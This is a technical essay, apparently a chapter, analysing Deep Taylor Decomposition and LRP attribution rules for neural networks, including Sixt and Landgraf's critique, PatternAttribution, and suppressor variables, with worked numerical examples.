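$$h_1 = [x_1 - x_2]^+ = 2, \qquad h_2 = [x_1 + x_2]^+ = 4, \qquad f = h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 = 4$$

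Both hidden neurons are active, so around this input $f = 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ and the gradient is (1.5, −0.5). The output is zero only where both neurons are off, and that area touches the input's linear region at a single point, the origin. A single expansion of the whole network must therefore use the origin as its root point if it is to stay in the region and distribute all of the output. Its scores are (4.5, −0.5), the same as those of gradient×input.

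### Constant root points and gradient×input

LRP-0 gives the same scores. The output passes a relevance of 2 to each hidden neuron. The first neuron splits this into 3 and −1, and the second splits it into 1.5 and 0.5, so the totals for the two inputs are 4.5 and −0.5.

A short calculation shows why LRP-0 and gradient×input agree in every ReLU network without biases. Suppose that each neuron $j$ in some layer has relevance equal to its activation times the output's slope with respect to it, $R_j = a_j g_j$. For an active neuron, $a_j$ equals the total $z_j$ that enters the ReLU, so the division in LRP-0 cancels:

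$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} \, z_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j = a_i g_i$$

where the sums run over the active neurons. The last step is the chain rule. Since the relation holds at the output, it holds in every layer, and at the input it is gradient×input. Sixt and Landgraf credit Shrikumar and colleagues with noticing this in 2016, and they cite later papers by Kindermans and colleagues (2016) and Ancona and colleagues (2018).

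Sixt and Landgraf's contribution was to extend the result from LRP-0 to locally constant root points, meaning root points that stay where they are when the input changes slightly. Write the relevance of a hidden neuron as $R_k = g_k (h_k - \tilde{h}_k)$, its slope times its distance from the root. If $\tilde{h}_k$ is constant, raising $h_k$ by one unit raises $R_k$ by $g_k$, which is exactly the effect on the network's output. Differentiating the relevance then amounts to ordinary backpropagation, and the recursion ends in

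$$R_i = R_i(\tilde{x}) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

where $R_i(\tilde{x})$ is whatever relevance remains at the root point. With the origin as root point and no relevance remaining there, this is gradient×input. Sixt and Landgraf point out that constant root points are a natural choice, since one could then search for a root once per linear region and reuse it. But DTD set out to find something more stable than the gradient, and in this case it returns the gradient. *AttnLRP* (2024), which extends LRP to the transformer networks used in language models, describes gradient×input as efficient but prone to noisy gradients and low faithfulness.

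The introduction to ORCHID's *DTD critique* (2024), a reading note on the paper, overstates this result by saying that DTD is equivalent to gradient×input. The note mentions only later that the root points must be constant, a condition that excludes most of DTD. For the neuron $[x_1 - x_2]^+$, the z⁺-rule's root point is $(x_2, x_2)$ and the w²-rule's is the point at which both coordinates equal the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so both root points change with the input. Among the rules discussed so far, only LRP-0 has a constant root point.

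The formula also contains one root point $\tilde{x}$ for the whole input layer, whereas DTD lets each neuron have its own. In the small network, that difference alone is enough to change the heatmap:

| Rule | Root point for $h_1$ | Root point for $h_2$ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (4.5, −0.5) |
| z⁺-rule | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (3.5, 0.5) |
| w²-rule | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (2, 2) |

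All six root points are admissible because they lie on the edge of the input's linear region. Each could also be treated as constant, because (1, 1) remains a root of $h_1$ when the input moves, and the scores would still be (3.5, 0.5). To get these scores from one expansion of the whole network, the root point would have to be about (0.67, 2), where the first neuron is off and the network still outputs 1.33. So DTD with constant root points need not reduce to gradient×input if each neuron may use a different one. This narrows Sixt and Landgraf's proposition but strengthens their overall case, because it adds to the freedom they object to.

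### Biases and the origin

The origin served as a root point above because the network had no biases. According to Sixt and Landgraf, DTD requires non-positive biases mainly to guarantee that the origin is a root point. They give a simple counterexample in which every bias is −1. A layer then outputs zero at the origin, as required, but its gradient there is also zero, so the origin cannot share a linear region with any input that produces a positive output.

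The neuron $[x_1 - x_2 - 1]^+$ outputs 1 at (3, 1). An expansion around the origin gives both inputs a score of zero and leaves the whole output unexplained. LRP-0, which uses the slope at the actual input, gives scores of 3 and −1, which sum to 2.

The counterexample undermines any argument that relies on the origin in a network with negative biases. It does not affect the guarantee for the z⁺-rule, which requires non-positive biases only to ensure that the rule's search path reaches a root. In this example, the path reaches the root (2, 1), and the scores are (1, 0).

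### Root points that move with the input

If the root point depends on the activations, differentiating the relevance brings in the derivative of the root point as well:

$$\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial h_m} = g_k \left( \delta_{km} - \frac{\partial \tilde{h}_k}{\partial h_m} \right)$$

Here $\delta_{km}$ is 1 if $k = m$ and 0 otherwise. The derivatives $\partial \tilde{h}_k / \partial h_m$ form the root point's Jacobian, a table of how each coordinate of the root point changes with each activation. DTD recommends that a root point be a possible input to the layer and that little relevance remain there. These conditions concern the root point's location and do not fix its Jacobian, which influences every score further down. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that DTD could justify any explanation and comment that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient".

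The effect appears when the small network's output neuron is changed to $f = [h_2 - h_1]^+$. At the same input, $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 4$, so $f = 2$. The output is zero wherever the two hidden activations are equal, and the root point under the z⁺-rule is (2, 2). All of the relevance therefore goes to $h_2$, and the hidden scores are (0, 2).

One can describe this root point in two ways. It may be the fixed point (2, 2), or it may be the point $(h_1, h_1)$, which happens to be (2, 2) for this input. The hidden scores are the same in either case, but the input scores are not:

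- If the root point is fixed, the second neuron's relevance is $h_2 - 2 = x_1 + x_2 - 2$. Its admissible non-negative roots run from (1, 1) to (2, 0), so the input scores lie between (2, 0) and (1, 1).
- If the root point moves, the second neuron's relevance is $h_2 - h_1 = 2x_2$, and the input scores are (0, 2).

The first input receives at least half of the output under one description and nothing under the other. Nobody could decide between the two descriptions by inspecting the network at (3, 1), because they differ only in what the root point would be for a slightly different input.

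### Does the training-free model escape?

LRP software does not compute a root point's Jacobian, because the training-free relevance model holds the factor $d_k$ in $R_k = h_k d_k$ constant and so drops its derivatives, including the terms that contain the Jacobian. The argument about moving root points therefore does not apply directly to the rules people use, even though Sixt and Landgraf intended their analysis to cover all of them.

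This escape can produce scores that do not match the inputs' effects on the output. Under the training-free model, the second neuron's relevance in the modified network is $4 \times 0.5$, with the 0.5 held constant. The z⁺-rule then divides the relevance of 2 in proportion to the contributions of 3 and 1, giving scores of (1.5, 0.5). But around this input the network computes $f = 2x_2$, so small changes to the first input have no effect on the output. Larger changes do not support the scores either, since setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1, while setting the second to zero lowers it to 0.

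The error comes from dropping the derivative. The first hidden neuron inhibits the output, and the exact recursion with the moving root point captures this through the Jacobian. The training-free model loses that information once the z⁺-rule assigns the inhibiting neuron zero relevance. Keeping the Jacobian term avoids the error in this case, but the objection is that DTD does not require one to keep it.

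Sixt and Landgraf also point out that $d_k$ cannot be constant across all inputs, because a different input can produce an entirely different output. They allow that it may be approximately constant if the root point stays in the input's linear region. That is true for LRP-0, where $d_k$ is the gradient, but not for the z⁺-rule. For the neuron $[x_1 - x_2]^+$, the z⁺-rule gives the first input a relevance of $x_1 \cdot (x_1 - x_2)/x_1$. The fraction, which is $d_k$ here, is 2/3 at (3, 1) and 1/3 at (3, 2), although both points lie in the same linear region.

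### How much freedom remains

"Any explanation" needs some qualification, and in their conclusion Sixt and Landgraf write "virtually any". Consider one active neuron whose relevance equals its activation. Choose whatever scores $r_i$ you like for its inputs, provided that they sum to $R_j$ and that no weight is zero. The root point that produces them is

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \frac{r_i}{w_{ij}}$$

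Moving from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ lowers the neuron's total by $\sum_i r_i = R_j$, which brings it to zero. The score of input $i$ is $w_{ij}(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = r_i$. So for a single neuron with unrestricted inputs, DTD permits every list of scores that conserves relevance.

Conservation fixes the total relevance that a neuron passes to its inputs, and an input with a weight of zero cannot receive any of it. In a convolutional network, each neuron in the early layers is connected to only a small patch of the image, so it can move relevance around within that patch but not beyond it. Shifting relevance between distant parts of the image would require different choices in the upper layers.

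Restricting the input domain narrows the range further. If the root point cannot have negative components, an input with a positive weight can never receive more than its own contribution $x_i w_{ij}$, and an input with a negative weight can never receive less than its own. In a network without biases, LRP-0 assigns scores exactly at these limits. For the original small network, the limits and the linear region allow every pair of scores of the form $(4.5 - c, \; c - 0.5)$ with $c \geq 0$. If the inputs also cannot exceed 4, $c$ ranges from 0 to 4 and the scores from (4.5, −0.5) to (0.5, 3.5). The input that raises the output may still receive more than the whole output or only an eighth of it. Sixt and Landgraf state more generally that the input domain does not provide a unique solution.

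A defender of DTD can reply that users fix one rule per layer in advance and apply it to every image, rather than choosing a root point for each neuron and image to produce a desired heatmap. This is a fair answer to the charge that DTD makes it easy to fabricate explanations for individual images, but a weaker one to the charge that DTD does not justify the rule. A network with 16 layers and three candidate rules for each still has about 43 million possible assignments, and a root point exists for each rule in each of them. In 2019, Montavon, Binder and colleagues offered criteria for choosing among rules, such as avoiding spurious variations and spreading relevance suitably, and advised asking which explanations people find easiest to understand. Sixt and Landgraf consider these criteria vague and conclude that no principled way of picking root points exists.

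### Smooth activations

The requirement to stay in one linear region comes from the kinks in the ReLU, so one might try a smooth activation function instead. Softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, is close to the ReLU for large positive and negative $z$ but bends gradually in between, so one can expand it around any point.

But the expansion is no longer exact after the first-order term. Softplus is about 2.13 at $z = 2$, and a first-order expansion around $z = -2$ estimates it at 0.60. Sixt and Landgraf note that a good approximation might need an unreasonable number of higher-order terms. (Softplus is also never exactly zero, so strictly speaking it has no roots.)

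The repeated expansion adds a second difficulty. The relevance in the top hidden layer contains a first derivative of the network. Expanding that relevance means differentiating it, which produces a second derivative, and the next layer down produces a third. In a ReLU network, all derivatives beyond the first are zero inside a linear region. With a smooth activation these terms remain, and a network of $n$ layers leads to derivatives of order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf prove that these terms appear and say that the behavior of long chains of them is unclear. They do not show that the resulting heatmaps would be bad.

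### Where the root points lie

Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the root points of the usual rules stay in the input's linear region. They built a network with 10 inputs and three layers of 10 ReLU neurons each, using random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs that gave an output above 0.1, computed the root points explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each root point with its gradient at the input. The heatmaps from their code matched those of Captum, a widely used software library, to within $10^{-8}$.

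If the root points were admissible, all of them would have the same gradient as the input. Under the γ-rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% did. LRP-0, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule also fell short of 100%. The share of admissible root points may be lower still, because the gradient can change between a root point and the input even if it is the same at both. Sixt and Landgraf also counted root points with exactly the same network output as the original input. They expected none but found 13.85% under the γ-rule. It is hard to see how comparing the input with a point that has the same output could explain that output.

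Sixt and Landgraf never trained the network they used as a counterexample. They argue that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and theirs does refute the claim that the rules always find admissible root points. But it provides little information about how often the rules fail in a trained image classifier. They expect the problem to be worse in larger networks, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, though they did not test this.

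Their text and pseudocode also locate the root points differently. In the text, as in DTD, the distance to the root depends on the neuron's activation, but in the pseudocode it depends on the neuron's relevance. The two distances agree when relevance equals activation, which is generally not the case below the top layer. The scores are the same either way, so the comparison with Captum could not reveal the difference. Under the pseudocode, a neuron with zero relevance would have its root point at the input itself and could count towards both percentages. If the code follows the pseudocode, the exact figures describe a variant of DTD's root points. The qualitative result probably still holds, because neither version has a mechanism that keeps root points inside the region.

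A defender of DTD could also argue that the test is the wrong one. The training-free model expands a simplified version of each neuron's relevance, and this version is linear wherever that neuron is active. A root point outside the network's linear region can therefore still be valid for the simplified version. This defence depends entirely on how well the simplified version matches the actual relevance between the input and the root point, which neither the 2015 experiments nor this test measured.

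### Work since the critique

Researchers have continued to derive rules from DTD since 2022. *AttnLRP* uses it for the products of two variable quantities in transformers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) objects that the resulting rules can give different explanations for two implementations of the same function. This is a related problem, since the explanation then depends on something other than what the network computes. The z⁺-rule has the same problem in the small example. Near (3, 1), the network with two hidden neurons computes the same function as the single neuron $[1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2]^+$, but the rule gives (3.5, 0.5) for the network and (4, 0) for the neuron.

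Other work analyses LRP without root points. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, treat LRP as a product of modified gradient matrices, one per layer. Alexander Binder was a co-author of the original papers on both LRP and DTD. One of their results concerns the αβ-rule with a weight of $1 + \beta$ on positive contributions and $-\beta$ on negative ones. Starting from a relevance of 1, the positive scores after $t$ layers can total at most

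$$2^{t-1} (1 + \beta)^t$$

and there is a similar limit for the negative scores. With β = 1 and three layers, the positive scores total at most 32. The network's weights do not appear in the limit, whereas the corresponding limit for the gradient grows with them. This supports the claim that such rules are more stable than the gradient, which was one of DTD's original aims, and the proof does not need a Taylor expansion.

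However, limiting the size of the scores does not make them meaningful, because an equal split among all inputs would also satisfy the limit. Binder and colleagues also have to choose β and γ by experiment. In perturbation tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks, reported in the paper's 2026 supplement, faithfulness fell when β was too high or γ too low.

Sixt and Landgraf did not see how to repair DTD. They recommend using several explanation methods and testing them in several ways. They also point to approaches with simpler justifications, such as finding which information could be deleted without changing the output, or how an input would have to change for the network to predict another class. They suggest replacing the network with a more interpretable model if it performs about as well.

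## The case for learning the root point from the data

Sixt and Landgraf saw no principled way to pick root points. Another group of researchers agrees that a network's weights don't determine which root point to use, but argues that it can be learned from the data. They first made this argument for linear models in brain imaging, two years before LRP appeared.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier on recordings from several channels, such as electrodes on the scalp, and read its weights as a map of where the activity of interest occurs. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this reading can be badly wrong. In one example, channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel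 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Channel 2 has as large a weight as channel 1 although it contains none of the signal, so a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

The misleading weight can even be the larger one. In the second example, two classes differ in channel 1 but not in channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, channel 2 has 0.04, and the best linear combination of both has 0.92. That combination gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

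Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector $w$ a filter, because it specifies how to extract an output $y = w^\top x$ from the data. They contrast it with a pattern $a$, which specifies how strongly each channel changes when the output changes:

$$x = a\,y + \text{noise}$$

If the noise is uncorrelated with $y$, only one pattern belongs to a given filter. Taking the covariance of both sides with $y$ gives

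$$a = \frac{\text{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2} = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\sigma_y^2}$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the output and $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. In the second example, the weights are proportional to (1, 2), channel 2 has a variance of 0.15, and its covariance with channel 1 is −0.30. The pattern's entry for channel 2 is therefore proportional to −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0, as it should be.

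The formula contains the data covariance $\Sigma_x$, so the same weights give different patterns on different data. One can read a filter directly as a pattern only if the channels are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say hardly ever happens in brain recordings.

### The root point as an estimate of the distractor

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, brought this argument to DTD. They split a neuron's input into a signal $s$, which varies with the neuron's output, and a distractor $d$, which the weights cancel:

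$$x = s + d, \qquad w^\top s = y, \qquad w^\top d = 0$$

For a neuron without a bias, the distractor is a root point because the neuron's weighted sum is zero there. Subtracting it from the input leaves the signal. Choosing a root point for DTD therefore amounts to estimating the distractor, and the weights alone are not enough to identify it.

The neuron with inputs (3, 1) and weights (1, −1) illustrates the problem. Suppose that its inputs follow $x = a\,y + (1, 1)\,\varepsilon$, where $y$ and $\varepsilon$ vary independently and $\varepsilon$ is a disturbance that affects both inputs equally. The weights cancel $\varepsilon$ and recover $y$ exactly for each of the following signal directions:

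| Signal direction $a$ | Input 1 | Input 2 | Distractor at (3, 1) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $\varepsilon + y$ | $\varepsilon$ | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| (0.5, −0.5) | $\varepsilon + y/2$ | $\varepsilon - y/2$ | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (0, −1) | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon - y$ | (3, 3) | (0, 2) |

The relevance in the last column is the weight times the signal, which Kindermans and colleagues consider the optimal attribution for a linear model. The network, input and output are the same in all three rows, but the relevance changes completely because the data differ.

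Each DTD rule is therefore right for some distribution. The z⁺-rule gives the scores in the first row, and the w²-rule gives those in the second. On the range $[0, h]$, the zᴮ-rule has its root point at $c = 3 - 6/(h+2)$ in both coordinates, so it approaches the third row as $h$ grows. LRP-0, with its root point at the origin, is right if the whole input is signal.

Sixt and Landgraf criticised how freely the root point can be chosen in DTD. On this account, the choice is free because DTD leaves out information needed to determine the root point, and that information may be available.

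### Learning the signal

The three conditions on $s$ and $d$ are too weak to identify the signal. For any vector $u$ with $w^\top u \neq 0$, the estimate $\hat{s} = u\,y / (w^\top u)$ satisfies them. Kindermans and colleagues therefore add the requirement that the estimated distractor should contain no information about the output. For a signal estimator $S$, they measure this by

$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v \, \text{corr}\big(w^\top x, \; v^\top (x - S(x))\big)$$

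The vector $v$ gives the best linear reconstruction of the neuron's output from what remains after subtracting the estimated signal. If the reconstruction fails completely, $\rho$ is 1. In the first row of the table, with $y$ and $\varepsilon$ both of variance 1, the signal direction (1, 0) leaves $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, which is uncorrelated with $y$, so $\rho = 1$. The w²-rule's direction leaves $\varepsilon + y/2$ in both inputs. Its correlation with $y$ is 0.45, so $\rho$ is about 0.55.

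An estimator is optimal if the remainder has zero covariance with the output, or equivalently if $\text{cov}[x, y] = \text{cov}[S(x), y]$. Assume also that the signal always lies along one direction, $S(x) = a\,w^\top x$. Then

$$\text{cov}[x, y] = a\,\sigma_y^2 \quad \Rightarrow \quad a = \frac{\text{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

This linear estimator is the pattern of Haufe and colleagues, derived from a different starting point.

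The covariance condition penalises only signal left in the distractor. For example, the estimator $S(x) = x$, which treats the entire input as signal, meets the condition because it leaves no distractor. Only the assumption of a single, fixed direction excludes distractor left in the signal, which is the noise that Kindermans and colleagues object to in LRP-0.

ReLU neurons need a further step. A neuron that is off passes nothing on, so its weights have to cancel the distractor only for inputs that activate it, and those inputs may have a distractor of their own. Kindermans and colleagues therefore use one direction $a_+$ for inputs with $y > 0$ and another, $a_-$, for the rest. Let $\mathbb{E}_+$ be the average over inputs that activate the neuron, $\mathbb{E}_-$ the average over the others, and $\pi_+$ the share of inputs that activate it. The covariance splits into two parts:

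$$\text{cov}[x, y] = \pi_+ \big(\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\big) + (1 - \pi_+)\big(\mathbb{E}_-[xy] - \mathbb{E}_-[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\big)$$

The covariance of the signal with $y$ splits in the same way. Requiring the two to match separately in each part, and putting $a_+ y$ in place of the signal, gives the two-component estimator:

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top \big(\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\big)}$$

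PatternAttribution is DTD with the root point $x - a_+ y$. If $a_{ij}$ is the entry of neuron $j$'s direction $a_+$ for input $i$, the propagation rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j w_{ij} \, a_{ij} \, R_j$$

A companion method, PatternNet, propagates $a_{ij}$ alone and produces an image of the estimated signal instead of a heatmap of contributions.

The shares $w_{ij} a_{ij}$ sum to one for each neuron because the denominator of $a_+$ makes $w^\top a_+ = 1$. Some shares can be negative, so the heatmaps need not be consistent. A hidden neuron that is switched off can receive relevance, as it can under the w²-rule, which is the special case in which $a$ is proportional to $w$. The backward pass stops at such a neuron, as it does for the gradient, so total relevance need not be conserved in a deep network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf also found that the method's heatmaps are insensitive to the later layers.

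### The experiments on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested their estimators on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three dense ones. They fitted the signal estimators on the first half of the ImageNet training images, fitted the vectors $v$ on the second half, and measured $\rho$ on the 50,000 validation images. Fitting the estimators took three to four hours on four graphics processors. Computing $\rho$ took about 24 hours per estimator because every neuron needs its own regression.

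Random directions removed almost none of the correlation between the remainder and the output. The weight vector, which corresponds to the w²-rule, removed some of it in the first layer but did little better than random directions in the higher layers. Both learned estimators removed much more throughout the network. They performed about equally well in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the dense layers. This is good evidence that a trained network's weights do not point along the signal, which is also what Haufe and colleagues had found for linear models.

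The second experiment was a perturbation test. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the patches by their total relevance, and replaced up to 100 of them with their average colour, starting with the highest-ranked. This altered up to about 16% of an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The two-component estimator lowered the network's confidence fastest, by a large margin, followed by LRP-0, the w²-rule, the linear estimator and a random ranking.

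The linear estimator scored far better than the weight vector on $\rho$, but its heatmaps did worse in the perturbation test. A high $\rho$ for individual neurons therefore does not guarantee a good heatmap for the network. The two experiments also omitted the z⁺-rule, which DTD prescribes for almost every layer, so they do not show that learning the root point improves on DTD in its recommended form.

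### Where the guarantees depend on data

PatternAttribution depends openly on a dataset, but DTD's own guarantees also rest on assumptions about the inputs. Data enter in four places:

- The input domain: at the network's input, the z⁺-rule's guarantee depends on how someone encoded the data. Centring the data at zero breaks it. A neuron with weights (1, 1) and inputs (3, −1) outputs 2, and the z⁺-rule then gives scores of (3, −1).
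- The box limits: for measurements without a natural range, the zᴮ-rule's limits have to come from a sample. A single outlier in that sample changes the explanation of every other input, and a later input may fall outside the box.
- The relevance model's training loss: nothing limits the min-max model's fitting error on inputs from a source other than its training data.
- The covariance estimate: PatternAttribution's directions are correct only for data like those used to fit them.

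The last of these can fail without warning. Suppose the signal direction in the three-row table changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1) after someone has fitted the estimator. The network still recovers $y$ perfectly, so monitoring its accuracy would not detect the change. But PatternAttribution continues to return (2, 0) for an input whose correct relevance is now (0, 2).

### Shifted inputs

A simpler change is to add a constant to every input. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same digits with pixel values from −1 to 0. It had the same weights, and only the first layer's biases differed:

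$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

where $m$ is the shift. The new bias cancels the shift exactly, so both networks have the same activations, gradients and outputs for every digit. Both were 98.3% accurate. The test is whether an explanation method gives both networks the same heatmap.

The plain gradient, PatternNet and PatternAttribution passed. Gradient×input failed, as did DTD with its root point at zero, which is LRP-0. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the input, failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a black one, because the value for black shifts with the data.

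The running example shows why LRP-0 fails. If we subtract $c$ from both inputs, the weights (1, −1) cancel the change, so the output stays the same without any adjustment to the bias. But LRP-0 now gives scores of $(3 - c, \; c - 1)$, the same scores that DTD gives the original input with the root point $(c, c)$. Shifting the data is therefore equivalent to moving the root point, so the choice of input encoding also determines the explanation.

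More attribution methods failed when Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a more uniform shift. The pattern appeared in the heatmaps of every method they tested except PatternAttribution. The black baseline no longer helped because the shift differed from pixel to pixel. The researchers did not test the zᴮ-rule, but it depends only on the distances $x_i - l_i$ and $x_i - h_i$, so it would pass the test if each pixel's limits moved with the data.

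They argue that PatternAttribution succeeds because its directions come from a covariance, which a constant shift does not affect. This is true of the linear estimator but not of the two-component formula as both papers print it. That formula averages $x$ over the inputs that activate the neuron and $y$ over all inputs. Adding $m$ to the inputs therefore adds $m\,(\mathbb{E}_+[y] - \mathbb{E}[y])$ to the numerator, which is not zero if the neuron is sometimes off.

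For example, suppose the signal direction is (1, 0) and $y$ averages zero over all inputs. On active inputs, $y$ is 2 or 4 and $\varepsilon$ is 1 or 3, independently and with equal probability. The formula then gives $a_+ = (1.6, 0.6)$ and scores of (3.2, −1.2) at the input (3, 1). Subtracting 2 from both coordinates of every input changes $a_+$ to (1, 0) and the scores to (2, 0). If the formula also averages $y$ over only the active inputs, the scores are (2, 0) with or without the subtraction. If the code did this, it would explain the identical heatmaps in the experiment.

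### Suppressor variables

In the heartbeat example, channel 2 is independent of the signal but improves the prediction. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, although age alone does not predict the disease.

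Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what common explanation methods do with such a feature. Their data have a class label of 1 or −1 and two features. The first is the label plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$, and the second is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$. The two noises have correlation $c$. The best classifier is linear, with weights

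$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha \, \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

With $c = -0.8$, $s_1^2 = 1$ and $s_2^2 = 0.15$, the second weight is more than twice the first. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. The second feature has no such association, so its correct score is zero. The table gives the second feature's score under each method when $c$ is not zero.

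| Method | What it computes | Score of the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | $-\alpha c s_1 / s_2$ |
| Linear pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output | 0 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in error without the feature | $\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$ |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling the feature | $2 \alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$ |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output at a fixed feature value, ignoring correlations | $-\alpha c s_1 x_2 / s_2$ |
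| M-plot | Average output over data with that feature value | 0 |
| FIRM | Spread of the M-plot | 0 |
| SHAP, marginal | Average effect of learning the feature's value, ignoring correlations | $-\alpha c s_1 x_2 / s_2$ |
| SHAP, conditional | The same, respecting correlations | Not zero |
| Shapley values of explained variance, one model | Feature's share of the model's fit | 0 |
| The same, with a new model for each subset | Feature's share of the fit across models | $(\alpha - 1) / \big(2\sqrt{s_1^2 + 1}\big)$ |
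| Counterfactual | Nearest input on the decision boundary | Not zero |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient times distance from a baseline | Not zero |
| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted near the input | Roughly proportional to the gradient |
| LRP and DTD | Relevance passed back from the output | Zero if the root point comes from the pattern |

Wilming and colleagues observe that every method with a score of zero uses the statistics of the training data. Conditional SHAP also uses them but still credits the suppressor, so using the data is not enough to prevent this.

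For LRP and DTD, the result depends on the rule and on the sign of a weight. In the heartbeat example, the z⁺-rule correctly gives the suppressor zero relevance, but only because its weight is −1. If the first feature is $y - x_2$ instead, the best weights are (1, 1). With $y = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, both inputs equal 1, and the z⁺-rule gives the suppressor half of the relevance.

The row for pixel flipping matters beyond these methods because pixel flipping is a perturbation test. Removing a suppressor makes the prediction worse, so a heatmap scores better in the test if it highlights the suppressor. Perturbation tests therefore cannot settle whether suppressors deserve credit. This bias also makes the VGG-16 results harder to interpret, because the method designed to ignore distractors did best in a test that favours crediting them. Perhaps suppressors have little influence on the ranking of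 image patches.

It is uncertain how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Many methods, including SHAP, LRP and DTD, failed to reject suppressors in the simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), but the data were built to contain them. The paper calls their effect in real applications hard to estimate and recommends that practitioners run simulations with realistic data from their own field. Wilming and colleagues add that real suppressors are rarely perfectly independent of the label, which makes the correct score unclear. Their analysis covers only a linear problem, whereas most explanation methods are meant for nonlinear networks.

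Haufe's group has since worked on nonlinear cases. In the 2026 version of their paper, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues formalise the definition of importance as the statistical association property, which requires that a method give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is associated with the target. This can be tested on the benchmarks they describe, XAI-TRIS for nonlinear image problems and GECOBench for gender classification in text, because the informative features are known in advance. PatternGAM and PatternLocal, both from 2025, extend the linear pattern to nonlinear models and satisfy the property under stated conditions. A controlled study from 2026 found that explanation methods favour visually striking image features, whether or not those features help with the task or occurred in training.

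PatternAttribution may not satisfy the property in a deep network. It defines each neuron's signal as whatever varies with that neuron's own output, and its derivation does not show that a chain of such steps keeps features unrelated to the class label out of the final heatmap.

### True to the model or true to the data

One objection is that an attribution should describe the network, and the network does use suppressors. If the second sensor in the heartbeat example breaks and reads 0 instead of 1, the output rises from 2 to 3. An engineer who maintains the system needs to know this, but a relevance of (2, 0) does not show it. On this view, the three rows of the earlier table should have the same explanation because the network is the same.

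Haufe, Wilming and colleagues reply by questioning what it means for a model to use a feature. If the heartbeat grows stronger by 1, both inputs rise, from (3, 1) to (4, 2), and the output stays at 2. The output depends on the second input only when someone changes that input alone. They also argue that most people want explanations for purposes that involve the world beyond the model, such as finding the causes of a disease or checking whether a hiring model exploits a person's sex. A non-zero score for sex could mean that the model exploits sex or that it removes the influence of sex from other features.

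The same dispute arose over Shapley values, which average the effect of learning a feature's value over all possible orders of learning the features. Computing them requires an assumption about the features that are still unknown. The interventional version draws their values independently of the known ones, and the observational version draws them from the data that match the known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that which version is better depends on the application.

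For the heartbeat example, let $y$ and $\varepsilon$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and ignore the ReLU. At the input (3, 1), the interventional version gives (3, −1), the same as LRP-0. For the observational version, the expected output is 1.5 given only the first input, 0 given only the second, and 2 given both, so the scores are (1.75, 0.25). The suppressor still gets some credit because it is informative once the first input is known. The observational version and the pattern disagree about the suppressor, so being true to the data can mean at least two things.

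Chen and colleagues' position seems right for DTD as well. The engineer with the broken sensor needs (3, −1), and the surgeon needs (2, 0). Data can determine the root point only after someone has decided which of their questions the heatmap should answer. DTD leaves that decision open because it is meant to explain the network's function but also requires root points that could occur as inputs, which is a condition on the data.

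## The case for choosing by axioms and approximation error

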